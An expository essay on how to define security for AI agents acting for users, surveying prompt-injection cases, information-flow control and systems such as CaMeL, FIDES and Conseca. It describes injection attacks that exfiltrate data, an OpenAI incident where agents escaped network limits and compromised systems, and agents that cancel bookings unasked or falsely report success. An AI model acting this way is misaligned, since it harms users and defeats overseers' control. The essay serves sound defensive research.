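# Which Properties Count as Security for AI Systems That Act on Users' Behalf

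## What security means and what changes when software acts for someone

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a payment account, in a loop to carry out a task for a person. Agents now read mail, compare prices, make purchases and send messages in their users' names. Much can go wrong without anyone breaking into a computer or stealing a secret, and researchers disagree about how much of it counts as a security problem.

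In the narrowest view, security means only the limits that ordinary software can enforce from outside the model. Broader views add other conditions: that information and actions fit the setting in which they occur, that outsiders cannot corrupt the agent's answers and choices, that the user can safely trust the agent, or that the agent protects the user even against the company that runs it. The choice of view determines which failures a security team looks for and which ones a company may treat as ordinary product faults.

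Millions of people already use agents of this kind. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up the company's Muse agent within a month and a half. He said about a quarter of them used it on any given day, and shopping was the most common use. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI opened its rival agent, Dots, to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December 2026. Dots can browse, send email and buy things through whatever accounts the user connects.

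### The classic aims

The vocabulary of computer security developed when many people shared one machine. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) starts with the problem this created. Users had different authority, and the machine had to enforce the differences. In an airline's system, a reservation clerk might be allowed to make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, while a boarding clerk might also be allowed to print the passenger list for his flights. The paper defines security as the techniques that control who may use or change a computer or the information in it.

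They sorted violations into three kinds, following security specialists of the time. In an unauthorised release, someone with no right to the information reads it. In an unauthorised modification, someone changes it, perhaps without ever seeing it. In an unauthorised denial of use, an intruder stops a rightful user from reading or changing it, and crashing the machine will do for that, as will firing a bullet into it. The matching aims now go by the names confidentiality, integrity and availability. (Saltzer and Schroeder themselves used "integrity" for something else, the reliability of storage and service when components fail by accident.)

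Much depends on what "unauthorised" means. For Saltzer and Schroeder, an act is unauthorised when it goes against the wish of the person who controls the information, whether or not it also breaks a rule that the system should have enforced. The intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user of the same machine, a possibility they considered the biggest complication.

They defined privacy as a socially defined ability to determine whether, when and to whom personal information goes. It was not their explicit subject, though they dealt with mechanisms that help to achieve it. They also did not count safeguards that only prevent accidents as protection, because such safeguards can work well and still be easy to bypass on purpose. For example, an "Are you sure?" prompt can keep a careless user from deleting a file, but it does nothing to stop a thief.

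Security in this sense is a negative requirement, meaning that no unauthorised use may occur by any route. Testing sample cases therefore gives almost no evidence that a system is secure, since ordinary use rarely touches the paths an attacker would look for. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that a designer must show that they have anticipated every possible threat, which is hard, and that concentrating on a few unbreakable mechanisms can create false confidence in the whole system.

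Several other terms come from the same tradition. A security policy is a set of rules for who may do what with which information, and a system is secure only relative to such a policy. An adversary is anyone who tries to cause a violation of the policy. A threat model is a description of who or what may cause harm, what they can do, and what the designers assume will work. A security property is a condition that a system should maintain even when someone tries to break it, though there is disagreement about whether the definition should mention someone trying to break it.

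Engineers in the early 1970s proposed enforcing a policy with a reference monitor, a component that checks every requested action against the policy and permits or refuses it. The monitor must be impossible to tamper with or bypass, and small enough to analyse and test completely. The trusted computing base is the wider set of parts, including hardware, that must work correctly for security to hold. A smaller set is better because the parts outside it can be faulty, or even hostile, without breaking the policy.

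All of this assumes that someone can write the policy down. Saltzer and Schroeder found that easy when the goal was to isolate users from one another completely. Once people wanted controlled sharing, attempts to state the goal precisely raised "many unsuspected questions of policy". Almost everything an agent does when it deals with hotels, airlines and colleagues on someone's behalf is controlled sharing.

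### How an agent works

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, describes an agent as a hybrid of conventional software and AI models. A large language model, a system trained on text to produce text, receives the task, plans the steps and carries them out. A memory holds facts and past actions. Tools connect the model to the outside world. Some fetch information, such as a web search, and others change things, such as a command that sends an email or writes a file.

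Suppose a user asks her agent to book a conference hotel for under 150 euros a night and tell the organiser when she will arrive. The software around the model puts together a text containing the developer's standing instructions, her request and a description of each available tool. The model then outputs a request to search for hotels by city and dates. The surrounding software runs the search, adds the results to the text and calls the model again, which may now output a request to open one hotel's page. This cycle repeats until the model outputs a final message to the user. The model never accesses the mailbox or payment account directly. It writes requests that other software carries out, and the step between the two is a natural place for a reference monitor.

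Everything the model reads in this loop arrives as one stream of text. Markers show where the user's words end and a web page begins, and developers train models to give the user's words more weight, but this training doesn't guarantee that they will. A conventional booking program, by contrast, treats a hotel's description as data to display, never as instructions to follow. When programmers mix data with instructions, for instance by pasting a customer's input into a database command, they can reliably fix the problem by passing the command and the input separately. Users also wouldn't want an agent to ignore every instruction it finds on a web page. A useful agent may need to follow one such as "To reserve a room at the conference rate, write to this address."

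In indirect prompt injection, attackers place instructions in content that an agent is likely to read, such as a web page or a document, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The text may be invisible to a human visitor, such as white letters on a white background. Kim and colleagues assign the technique to an external adversary, who cannot address the agent directly but can alter the material it will retrieve. They regard this as the most constrained of their three threat models and a highly realistic one. The other two concern an adversary who can feed text into the agent's own input and one who can reach its internal parts, such as the model or the memory. They also cite attacks in which prompt injection exposed private repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store code.

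An agent's exposure to attack depends on its design. Kim and colleagues compare agents on seven dimensions, including how much the agent relies on untrusted material, how sensitive its accessible data is, who sets the order of its steps, and whether it can only read or also act. More flexibility on any dimension generally gives attackers more ways to attack. An agent that books hotels is near the flexible end of these four because it reads pages that anyone may have written, can open personal documents, lets the model choose the next step, and can spend money.

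### The confused deputy

The problem of software using one party's authority to follow another's instructions is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a system directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost.

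Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The part of the compiler that wrote debugging output was correct when written, and became wrong only when someone added the licence. He concluded that the problem was that the compiler acted on authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and had no way to indicate which it was using for a given act. He favoured capabilities as the remedy. A capability is an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. A user who wants debugging output in a file must then supply a token for that file, so a user with no token for the billing records cannot direct the compiler to them.

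An agent under prompt injection is a confused deputy in much the same way. Its user is its principal, the person or organisation on whose authority it acts. The attacker has no authority over the user's mailbox, but the agent does, and the attacker can supply text that the agent may act on. Hardy's point about correct parts also applies. A tool that reads web pages and a tool that sends email may each work correctly, and the weakness appears when one agent has both.

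The parallel is limited because Hardy's user was entitled to name an output file, whereas the author of a hotel's page has no general right to command the visitor's agent. The remedy is also harder to transfer. When the model issues a plain tool request to send an email, the request doesn't record whether the user's words or the page's words prompted it, so the software that runs it cannot determine whose authority to check.

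### One booking, six failures

The hotel task can go wrong in at least six ways that matter to the argument over what security covers.

1. Hidden text on a web page makes the agent send the user's passport scan to a stranger.
2. Hidden text makes the agent pick the attacker's hotel, which is within her budget.
3. The agent tells the organiser that she will arrive late because of a medical appointment.
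4. The agent cancels another of her bookings, which it judged redundant.
5. The agent reports a booking that in fact failed.
6. The agent favours a hotel that pays the provider, the company that builds or runs the agent.

Only the stolen passport scan falls plainly under the classic definition. An adversary causes a stranger to read a document he has no right to see, against the wishes of the woman who controls it. The agent had permission to open the scan and to send mail, but the disclosure is still unauthorised. Saltzer and Schroeder knew that a program running with a user's authority can copy her data to a place where others may read it, and they judged authorisation by her wishes as well as by what the machine allowed.

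The steered booking involves the same technique and the same sort of attacker, but it is hard to say what he has violated. No secret leaves the machine, he has changed only his own web page, which he is entitled to edit, and the user gets a room at a price she accepted in advance. To call this a loss of integrity, one has to treat the agent's choice, or the working text from which the model produces it, as something of hers that outsiders may not modify. That extension seems reasonable, but it must still allow hotels to influence guests legitimately, as an honest advertisement on the same page would. Checking for hidden commands is not enough to distinguish an attack from legitimate influence. Kim and colleagues list a separate attack in which the adversary plants harmful data without any instructions, and a fabricated guest rating could steer the booking just as well.

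The medical appointment case involves no attacker. The user told the agent to write to the organiser, so the organiser was a proper recipient of the message, and the agent was free to consult her calendar. She would object to one detail passing from one setting into another. The disclosure is a security violation if "unauthorised" means only "against the wish of the person who controls the information", but not if a violation also requires an unauthorised reader. In that case, Saltzer and Schroeder's separate definition of privacy gives a reason to classify it as a privacy problem. Still, they did want systems that could control information after its release, and gave the example of a tax adviser who must not pass a client's income details to a firm that compiles mailing lists. Computer systems that could do this were rare in 1975, and their mechanisms were incomplete.

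To the user, the cancelled booking looks like an attack on integrity or availability, because a record she relied on was removed against her wishes. For the hotel, a properly authenticated customer cancelled. Saltzer and Schroeder exclude accidents from security, which counts against calling this a security failure. However, US military rules of their time called for protection against inadvertent as well as deliberate access to secrets, and some legal definitions of a security incident include accidents. Practitioners do not separate accidents from attacks when they worry about agents. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz, who will not trust Muse or Dots with his email or bank details, feared both that others could take advantage of such agents and that the agents could exceed their users' instructions.

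It is unclear whether this agent exceeded its authority. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises assistants that "find ways to help before you ask", and removing a duplicate reservation might count as help, though in one of the examples there, a refund request waits for the user's approval. The classic framework offers little guidance here. Saltzer and Schroeder treated the principal as the individual guiding the computation, and said they were avoiding the complication that the user, the programmer and whoever maintains the program may share responsibility for an act. That complication is hard to avoid when an agent selects its own steps.

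A false report of success is arguably a security failure, although no outsider has read or altered anything and it resembles the defects that Saltzer and Schroeder set aside under "reliability". Operators of secure systems keep an audit log, a record of who did what, and would treat a falsified log as serious because it hides every other failure. The agent's closing message is the only log that most users will ever read. A user wrongly told that a hotel room is booked will not look for another, and will discover the error at the reception desk. Kim and colleagues move some way towards this view by including hallucination, a model's production of plausible falsehoods, among the existing risks that agents magnify. But they stress the harm that follows when an agent acts on the falsehood, which is a narrower concern than whether the agent tells its user the truth.

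Whether favouring a hotel that pays the provider counts as a security failure depends on whom the threat model trusts. In the usual analysis, the provider belongs to the trusted computing base. It wrote the instructions, runs the software and may have obtained the user's consent in its terms of service, so nothing it does with the ranking of hotels looks like an intrusion. It is entitled to the inside access that Kim and colleagues ascribe to their strongest adversary. One may therefore treat the favouring as a conflict of interest and leave it to consumer law. The incentive is real, since Meta plans to offer Muse free to most people and to collect a fee, which it expects businesses to pay, on the transactions Muse helps to bring about. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, points out that delegated shopping also gives Meta more influence over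 which sellers people find.

A fee on completed sales does not show that Muse ranks paying sellers higher. A uniform fee would give the provider a reason to favor hotels that pay over hotels that do not, though not to favor one paying hotel over another. If this affected Muse's rankings, the user could end up in the same room, at the same price, as if an attacker had hidden text on the hotel's page, but a threat model that trusts the provider would cover only the attack.

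## Security as limits enforced outside the model

People can run a program they know nothing about because the operating system limits which files it can open and which devices it can use. The narrowest view of agent security applies the same approach to AI models. On this view, an agent is secure when prohibited actions and prohibited information flows cannot happen, whatever the model outputs.

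*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several US universities and elsewhere, makes a full case for enforcing security limits outside the model. It builds on a 2025 workshop of security researchers. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) set out the workshop's discussions and eleven case studies in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*.

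### The model as an untrusted component

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* places the model outside the trusted computing base. The designer assumes nothing about the model's behaviour, because an attacker may have manipulated it, it may have misread the request, or someone may have planted a backdoor in it during training. The designer trusts only the operating system, the mechanisms that isolate the agent, the policy, and the reference monitor that applies the policy.

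The action boundary separates the model from everything worth protecting. It consists of the interfaces for opening files, running commands, contacting other computers and saving persistent data. The monitor checks each of the model's requests at this boundary before other software carries it out. A web page can therefore fool the model completely without making the agent insecure. The paper states explicitly that a prohibited action blocked before execution is not a security violation.

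The cause of a prohibited action does not matter either. The paper's case studies concern outside attackers, but its requirements apply equally when the model makes a mistake or pursues aims of its own. This view also covers accidents, which Saltzer and Schroeder set aside, provided they involve an action or a flow that the policy prohibits.

The design rests on four older principles. Under least privilege, the agent gets only the permissions its task requires. For the hotel task, these might be searching, making one payment below the price limit and sending one message to the organiser. Tamper resistance requires that nothing can alter the monitor or its policy. Complete mediation requires that nothing can bypass the monitor, so it must check even a request that resembles one it approved a minute ago. Secure information flow governs what happens to data after the agent has gained access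 to it. An agent may have good reason to read the calendar and to write to the organiser, but no reason to copy calendar details into the message.

The alternative to external limits is to train the model to ignore malicious instructions, which developers already do. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to writing software that is always helpful, harmless and resistant to attack, a strategy that fifty years of computer security have shown to be insufficient. One problem is that attackers can try repeatedly. If a trained defence stops 99 percent of attacks, an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once.

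Attackers also adapt to the defences they face. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which such attackers beat most of twelve published defences more than 90 percent of the time. A second model that screens the first one's inputs has the same weakness, since an attacker can write text to manipulate it too.

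Training can still help. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that a more robust model reduces the burden on other defences, and objects only to making it the sole barrier. Perplexity, which runs agents for millions of users, takes a milder position in its reply to a US government request for information, *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The reply treats fixed policy checks, meant for high-consequence actions, as one layer among several.

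### Two failures in released products

The security researcher Johann Rehberger, a co-author of the workshop report, had published both of the following cases on his blog.

The ChatGPT app for macOS had a feature called Memories, which carried information about a user from one conversation to the next. An attacker could plant instructions there through a malicious document or website. The app would then send all of the user's later conversations to the attacker's server, hidden in requests for an invisible image.

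*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes this mainly as a failure of tamper resistance, because outsiders could write to the app's memories, which the app presumably treated as the user's own preferences. The app also had more privilege than it needed, since it could contact any server at any time, regardless of the user's request. No rule about information flow stopped the app from sending private text to an unknown destination.

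OpenAI's fix was an additional check on which web addresses ChatGPT will contact. Christodorescu and colleagues say this makes theft harder, but they point out that judging whether a web page is trustworthy often depends on a classifier, a model that sorts inputs and makes some errors. At a minimum, they would have a person approve each memory before the app stores it.

The other case concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It asked for the developer's approval before running many of the commands that could send data to unknown places, but Anthropic had mistakenly exempted a common network-testing command. Text hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret access keys and send them to an outsider through that command. The paper identifies least privilege and secure information flow as the principles violated. The agent did not need to run every command with any arguments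 at any time, and nothing restricted the keys to their intended destinations.

The approval mechanism followed its list correctly, but the list mistakenly exempted this command from approval, so the command ran. A better list would have required approval for this command, but a rule about the keys themselves would have applied to any command that carried them. That may be why secure information flow is the only principle the paper finds violated in all eleven cases.

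### How information flow control works

Plain tool requests carry no record of whose words prompted them, and information flow control supplies a cautious version of that record. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe FIDES, an agent they built at Microsoft using this method, in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*.

Every piece of data first gets a two-part label. The integrity part marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality part lists who may read it. In the hotel task, the user's request is trusted. An entry she wrote in her calendar is also trusted, but only she may read it. A hotel's web page is untrusted, and anyone may read it.

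When software derives new data from old, the new data's label takes the stricter value of each part of the old labels. Formally, the labels form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels have a least upper bound, called their join and written ⊔. If z derives from x and y, then label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y). Joining trusted with untrusted gives untrusted. Joining two lists of readers gives their intersection, so if A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both.

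Before each tool call, the monitor compares the labels with the policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules. A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the request and its contents are trusted. A message may go out only if every recipient is a permitted reader. The second rule does not prevent prompt injection by itself, but it limits what an attacker can gain from it.

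Data is hard to track through a language model. In an ordinary program, software can follow each value separately, and a total computed from two prices depends only on those prices. A language model computes its output from all the text in its context, and nobody can yet reliably tell which passages influenced which words. An instruction on the hotel's page may have influenced a sentence that seems to be about the calendar. The only safe assumption is that the output inherits every restriction on every input, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the union of the input labels.

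Under this rule, labels only get stricter. Once the model has read one private calendar entry and one hotel page, its working text is untrusted and only the user may read it. Everything it writes afterwards carries the same label. It can no longer book a room, because the request would be untrusted, or write to the organiser, who is not a permitted reader. Researchers call this label explosion, and when it leaves every piece of data with the strictest label, the labels no longer distinguish one piece from another.

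Costa and colleagues measured how policy checks affect task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office settings. Its tests can include malicious instructions planted in the material the agent reads. With no attacker present, a basic agent running on GPT-4o completed 98.8 percent of the banking tasks without policy checks and 37.5 percent with them. On the messaging tasks, the completion rate fell from 93.3 to 20 percent.

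FIDES recovers part of the loss by keeping untrusted text from the planning model. It stores the text under a name, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading the contents. When the plan depends on the contents, a separate model with no tools can read them and answer in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, so a policy may allow it where it would block free text. If the format allows only a time of day, the reply to "When does she arrive?" cannot mention a medical appointment. With policy checks on, FIDES completed 52.5 percent of the banking tasks and 47.6 percent of the messaging tasks. It did worse than the basic agent on travel tasks, many of which use tools that the policy allowed even after the agent had read untrusted text.

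Other losses require deliberate exceptions. Declassification permits a specified release of confidential information, as when the user allows the organiser to learn her arrival time. Endorsement lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a defined purpose. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email containing a to-do list of ten items. If the user endorses the email, the agent can carry out all ten, whereas if the agent reads it without endorsement, the user must approve each action separately.

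The agent Prudentia can request endorsement but not declassification, because whether releasing information is appropriate depends too much on the situation. Someone must authorise every exception. Authentication helps only a little, because a digital signature can prove that a page came from a hotel but not that its contents can be trusted.

Even with perfect labelling, some information leaks. An observer who sees which tools an agent calls may infer something about the private data that led to those calls. Costa and colleagues accept this leakage because a rule strict enough to prevent it would in effect forbid the agent from doing anything visible after reading a secret.

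### The hotel booking under CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined these ideas in CaMeL, the system described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL builds on a proposal the programmer Simon Willison made in 2023. It uses two models, as Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A privileged model reads the user's request, but no web pages or emails, and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material but has no tools. For the hotel task, the plan might look like this:

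1. Search for hotels in the city on the conference dates.
2. Have the quarantined model extract each hotel's name, price and distance from the venue.
3. Pick the nearest one under 150 euros.
4. Book it.
5. Take the arrival time from the calendar and send it to the organiser.

An interpreter runs the program. It tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks the tags against the policy before every tool call. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but unlike the tokens Hardy favoured, they describe data and do not by themselves grant access to anything.

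Suppose a hotel's page contains hidden instructions to send the passport scan. Only the quarantined model reads the page, and that model cannot open files or send mail. The plan has no step that uses the scan, and the page cannot add one. If hotels did require a copy of the passport, the plan would include a step for sending it, and an attacker could try to replace the hotel's address with their own. Willison's original design had no defence against that. In CaMeL, tags show that the address came from a web page, so a policy can block sending the scan there or require the user's approval first.

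Hidden text that promotes a hotel is harder to stop. It may cause the quarantined model to report a false distance that makes the attacker's hotel seem nearest. The program then runs exactly as the privileged model wrote it and books that hotel for less than 150 euros. The tags correctly show that the hotel's name came from an untrusted page, but so did the name of every other hotel. A policy based on these tags therefore can't block this booking without blocking all of them. The remaining option is to ask the user to approve the booking, but the user would see only an ordinary hotel at an acceptable price.

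Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and that no injection covered by its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a lower completion rate of 67 percent. With either figure, the benchmark supports the claim that such a design can stop this kind of attack with a moderate reduction in completed tasks. However, the attacks were a fixed set, and Narisetty and colleagues warn that trained defences also looked strong on fixed sets until someone tailored attacks to them.

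Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads are a more lasting problem. A conference page may tell attendees to write to a certain address for the reduced rate. A human assistant who read that would write to the address, but CaMeL can do so only if the privileged model planned for that possibility before anyone opened the page. Costa and colleagues classified more than 40 percent of AgentDojo's banking and messaging tasks as ones where the right actions depend on the data.

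CaMeL also does not cover attacks that change only the text shown to the user. A poisoned document may produce a misleading summary, or a summary may repeat an attacker's instruction to the reader. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers explicitly chose not to protect against such attacks, and Tallam and Miller note that the system does not inspect the agent's final output. FIDES treats replies to the user as inconsequential by default.

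This choice affects the scores. With policy checks on, AgentDojo's scoring still recorded three successful attacks against FIDES. Costa and colleagues inspected them by hand and reduced the number to zero. They corrected the benchmark's results where the policy had blocked the tool call, where the policy allowed the action, and where the attack had only altered text. Someone who counts a corrupted answer as a security failure would not accept all of those corrections.

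### What newer versions add

Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparing agents by completed tasks is unfair to designs like these. Such defences cut task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 percent, but the undefended agents never have to wait for a person, whereas real products stop and ask before consequential actions. A fairer measure would be how often an agent must ask. Prudentia, which tells the model the labels and policies so that it can take them into account when planning, needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions than FIDES.

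CaMeL checks its policies one tool call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage that checks the whole plan before any tool runs. This stage can enforce rules about order, such as no cancellation before an approval, and rules that something must eventually happen, such as the organiser receiving a message. When a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns the offending sequence of steps and the model tries again. The check can establish that a plan contains a booking step, but not that the hotel's server will accept the booking.

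*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents that each run CaMeL can still be insecure when connected. One agent included a summary of untrusted material in its instructions to the next, which treated the whole message as its user's words. The paper's remedy is to send instructions and data through separate channels. In the paper's tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and not at all with the separate channels. Task completion fell, but only modestly for the strongest models.

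Agents that operate a screen are harder to control because the same click may log in, delete a file or open a malicious site. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a long plan with branches for everything the screen might show, such as a cookie banner. Their agent kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. Attackers could not add steps to the plan, but a fake banner could still lead the agent down a branch the plan already contained. The paper calls this branch steering, and it closely resembles the steered hotel booking.

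### Objections about containment and policy

A capable model might break out of its limits. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident at OpenAI in which agents did so without direction from an outside attacker. It happened during internal training and evaluation, with some of the models' safeguards switched off. The agents used a shared software package service to get around network restrictions and to communicate between runs that OpenAI meant to isolate. They also compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

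The paper replies that the limits were incomplete. The package service could contact the internet on the agents' behalf, so mediation was not complete, and agents in different runs could write to the same storage, so information could flow between them. That diagnosis is convincing, but it was made after the event. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning that a designer must anticipate every route matters more here, because the untrusted component now searches for routes itself. The paper concedes that such containment is difficult to build, particularly when it depends on large general-purpose services.

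A monitor can enforce a policy perfectly while the agent does something the user never wanted, as in the Claude Code case, where the rules included the exemption. The paper acknowledges this: "Policy enforcement does not establish that the policy captures intended constraints". The meaning of words such as "sensitive" and "harmful" depends on context, users leave much unsaid, and translating requests in ordinary language into formal policies remains an open problem.

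The paper defends explicit policies by arguing that leaving authorisation to the model does not remove the ambiguity. With a written policy, people can at least see why the monitor allowed an action, analyse the rules before anything goes wrong, and tighten them without losing earlier protections. This is a good argument against relying on training alone, but a weaker one against the view that security should include what the user meant, because someone has to notice a gap in the policy before it can be fixed, and a person booking a hotel will probably never read the policy.

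### Which of the six failures count

The stolen passport scan counts as a security failure under almost any sensible policy, and it is the failure this approach handles best. The cancelled booking counts only if the policy requires approval for cancellations. If it does, the cancellation is a security failure even though the agent was trying to help and no attacker was involved.

Whether the medical appointment is disclosed also depends on the policy. A rule that only permitted readers may receive calendar data would stop the disclosure, but it would also stop the arrival time from being sent unless the user made an exception or the software extracted the time alone. Kolluri and colleagues use a more lenient policy for tools that send data, which allows a message if every recipient may read the contents or if nothing untrusted influenced the decision to send it. Costa and colleagues explain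 this leniency by presuming that a disclosure prompted only by trusted material is intentional. In the hotel task, the user's own request prompted the message, so this policy would let the appointment go out with it, though she never intended that.

Under the narrow view, the steered booking generally does not count as a security violation, since the agent performs a permitted action within the price limit. Li and colleagues at Perplexity use a broader definition, which counts as integrity violations both buying from one vendor when another offers the same quality for less and giving users misleading information. The false report of a booking would qualify under their definition, but not under a policy that governs only actions and flows, because the report goes to the person entitled to read it.

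This definition also excludes the case of the hotel that pays the provider. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lets an authorised user, an administrator or the application's developer set the policy, and assumes that whatever enforces it can be trusted. A provider that sets the policy and runs the monitor enforcing it can therefore rank hotels as it likes without violating the policy.

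## Security as information and actions that fit their context

Some researchers hold that an agent is secure when each disclosure and each action suits its context, and that it can fail this test even with no attacker present. For example, a user may ask an agent to send her arrival time to a conference organiser, when the same calendar entry also mentions a medical appointment. A reference monitor can keep the appointment out of the message only if somebody has given it a rule that separates the appointment from the arrival time. These researchers consider getting that rule right to be part of security.

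Few facts or actions are safe or dangerous in themselves. *Privacy and Security Challenges in AI Agents* (Chaudhuri, 2025) gives the example of a Social Security number, which an agent needs to file its user's taxes but not her expense claims. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) makes a similar point about deleting emails. Whether that is appropriate depends on what the emails contain, whether the account is for work, and whether the user wants to erase sensitive messages or clear out junk. Any fixed rule will be too strict in some settings and too loose in others, and a general-purpose agent works in too many settings for anyone to write a rule for each in advance.

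Even recognising an attack requires context. For example, a colleague's urgent email might tell the agent to forward every message about security flaws. Obeying is a failure if the user only asked the agent to sort her mail, but it is part of the task if she told the agent to do whatever her urgent emails request.

### Five parameters of a disclosure

The standard comes from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Mireshghallah (2025), in *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?*, explains that under this theory, whether information is private depends on who will see it and for what purpose, not on the information itself. *Loose Lips* (2026), which tests disclosure in conversations between agents, gives the example of medical data that a patient may properly share with a physician but would not expect a bank's loan officer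 to see.

The theory describes any flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition on which the information is shared). One such condition is confidentiality, under which the recipient agrees not to pass the information on. Each setting has norms about which combinations of these parameters are acceptable, and a flow that breaks them violates privacy.

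In the hotel task, the agent is the sender, the organiser is the recipient and the user is the subject. When the agent sends the arrival time, the type of information is a travel detail, and the condition is that the organiser needs it to plan. The norms of conference travel allow that. When the agent adds the medical appointment, the sender, recipient and subject stay the same, but the type is now health information, which the organiser doesn't need. Sharing the appointment could be proper with a different recipient, such as her doctor, or under a different condition, for instance if she had asked the agent to explain to the organiser why she needed a later speaking slot.

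This explains what went wrong even though the user had permitted every access. Saltzer and Schroeder's test of her wishes leads to the same conclusion, but an agent cannot consult a wish that she never expressed. In that case, a norm can still guide the agent before it acts.

Mireshghallah's example of such a failure comes from an OpenAI livestream in December 2024. The presenters used ChatGPT to organise a Secret Santa, a gift exchange in which nobody should know who is buying for whom. ChatGPT drafted an email to the whole group, listing everyone's gifts and telling them to keep the gifts a surprise. A filter for sensitive data would not have stopped the email, because a gift idea is secret only from particular people.

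### From disclosures to actions

Tsai and Bagdasarian, both at Google, extended the idea from information flows to everything an agent does. Their system, Conseca, uses a language model to write a new security policy for each task. The model receives the user's request, documentation for the tools, and trusted context, which is information the developer believes attackers cannot alter. In the prototype, the trusted context included the date, file names and the users' email addresses, but not the contents of emails.

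For each tool, the generator specifies whether the agent may use it in this task, what limits apply to the call's arguments, and why. When the request was to answer urgent work emails for a user named Alice, the policy allowed the agent to send email only from Alice, to addresses at her company, and with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbade deleting anything because the task did not involve deletion. A reference monitor then enforces the policy, and nothing the agent reads later can change it.

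Tsai and Bagdasarian tried this on 20 file and email tasks that required some judgement, such as deciding which files were important. Without any policy, the agent completed an average of 14 tasks over five trials. It completed 12 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. They also planted an email containing a request to forward messages about security flaws. The agent without a policy forwarded them even when its task was only to categorise mail. Conseca blocked forwarding in every task except the one that involved carrying out the requests in urgent emails.

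This is a small trial with one planted message, and Tsai and Bagdasarian call the system a proof of concept. Still, it shows that a policy made for the specific situation can block something that a general permissive rule allows, with only a small further drop in completed tasks.

For the hotel task, such a generator would probably permit a search, a booking and a message to the organiser, and forbid cancellations because the request does not require any. That would stop the agent from cancelling the booking it judged redundant. The medical appointment is harder to protect because the prototype expresses its limits as text patterns, which can restrict who receives a message but can hardly cover every phrase that would reveal a health problem.

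### Withholding what the task does not need

An agent cannot disclose information it never receives. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built on this principle for agents that deal with outside parties such as restaurants and clinics. It uses two language models. The first, called the minimiser, reads the user's task and data and selects the items the task requires. The second talks to the outside party and has access only to those items.

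Given the task t and the user's data U, the minimiser M selects U_min = M(t, U). When the outside party asks a question q, the second model answers from q, t and U_min. The minimiser never receives q, so even a persuasive question can't enlarge the selection. An honest party may still need more data. For example, a doctor may ask about habits that the user's request didn't mention. The system then passes the question to the user, who can approve that one item.

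The design addresses context hijacking, in which the outside party tricks the agent into acting as if it were in a different setting. In one example, an agent booking a restaurant table reads that aliens have invaded and will attack the Earth unless it reveals the user's age. Bagdasarian and colleagues tested agents on invented user profiles with 26 fields each, such as phone number, medications and religious beliefs. When the questions were plain, an ordinary agent running on Google's Gemini Ultra protected 94 percent of the data it should have withheld. That fell to 45 percent when a single question contained such a story. An agent with the minimiser protected 97 percent under attack.

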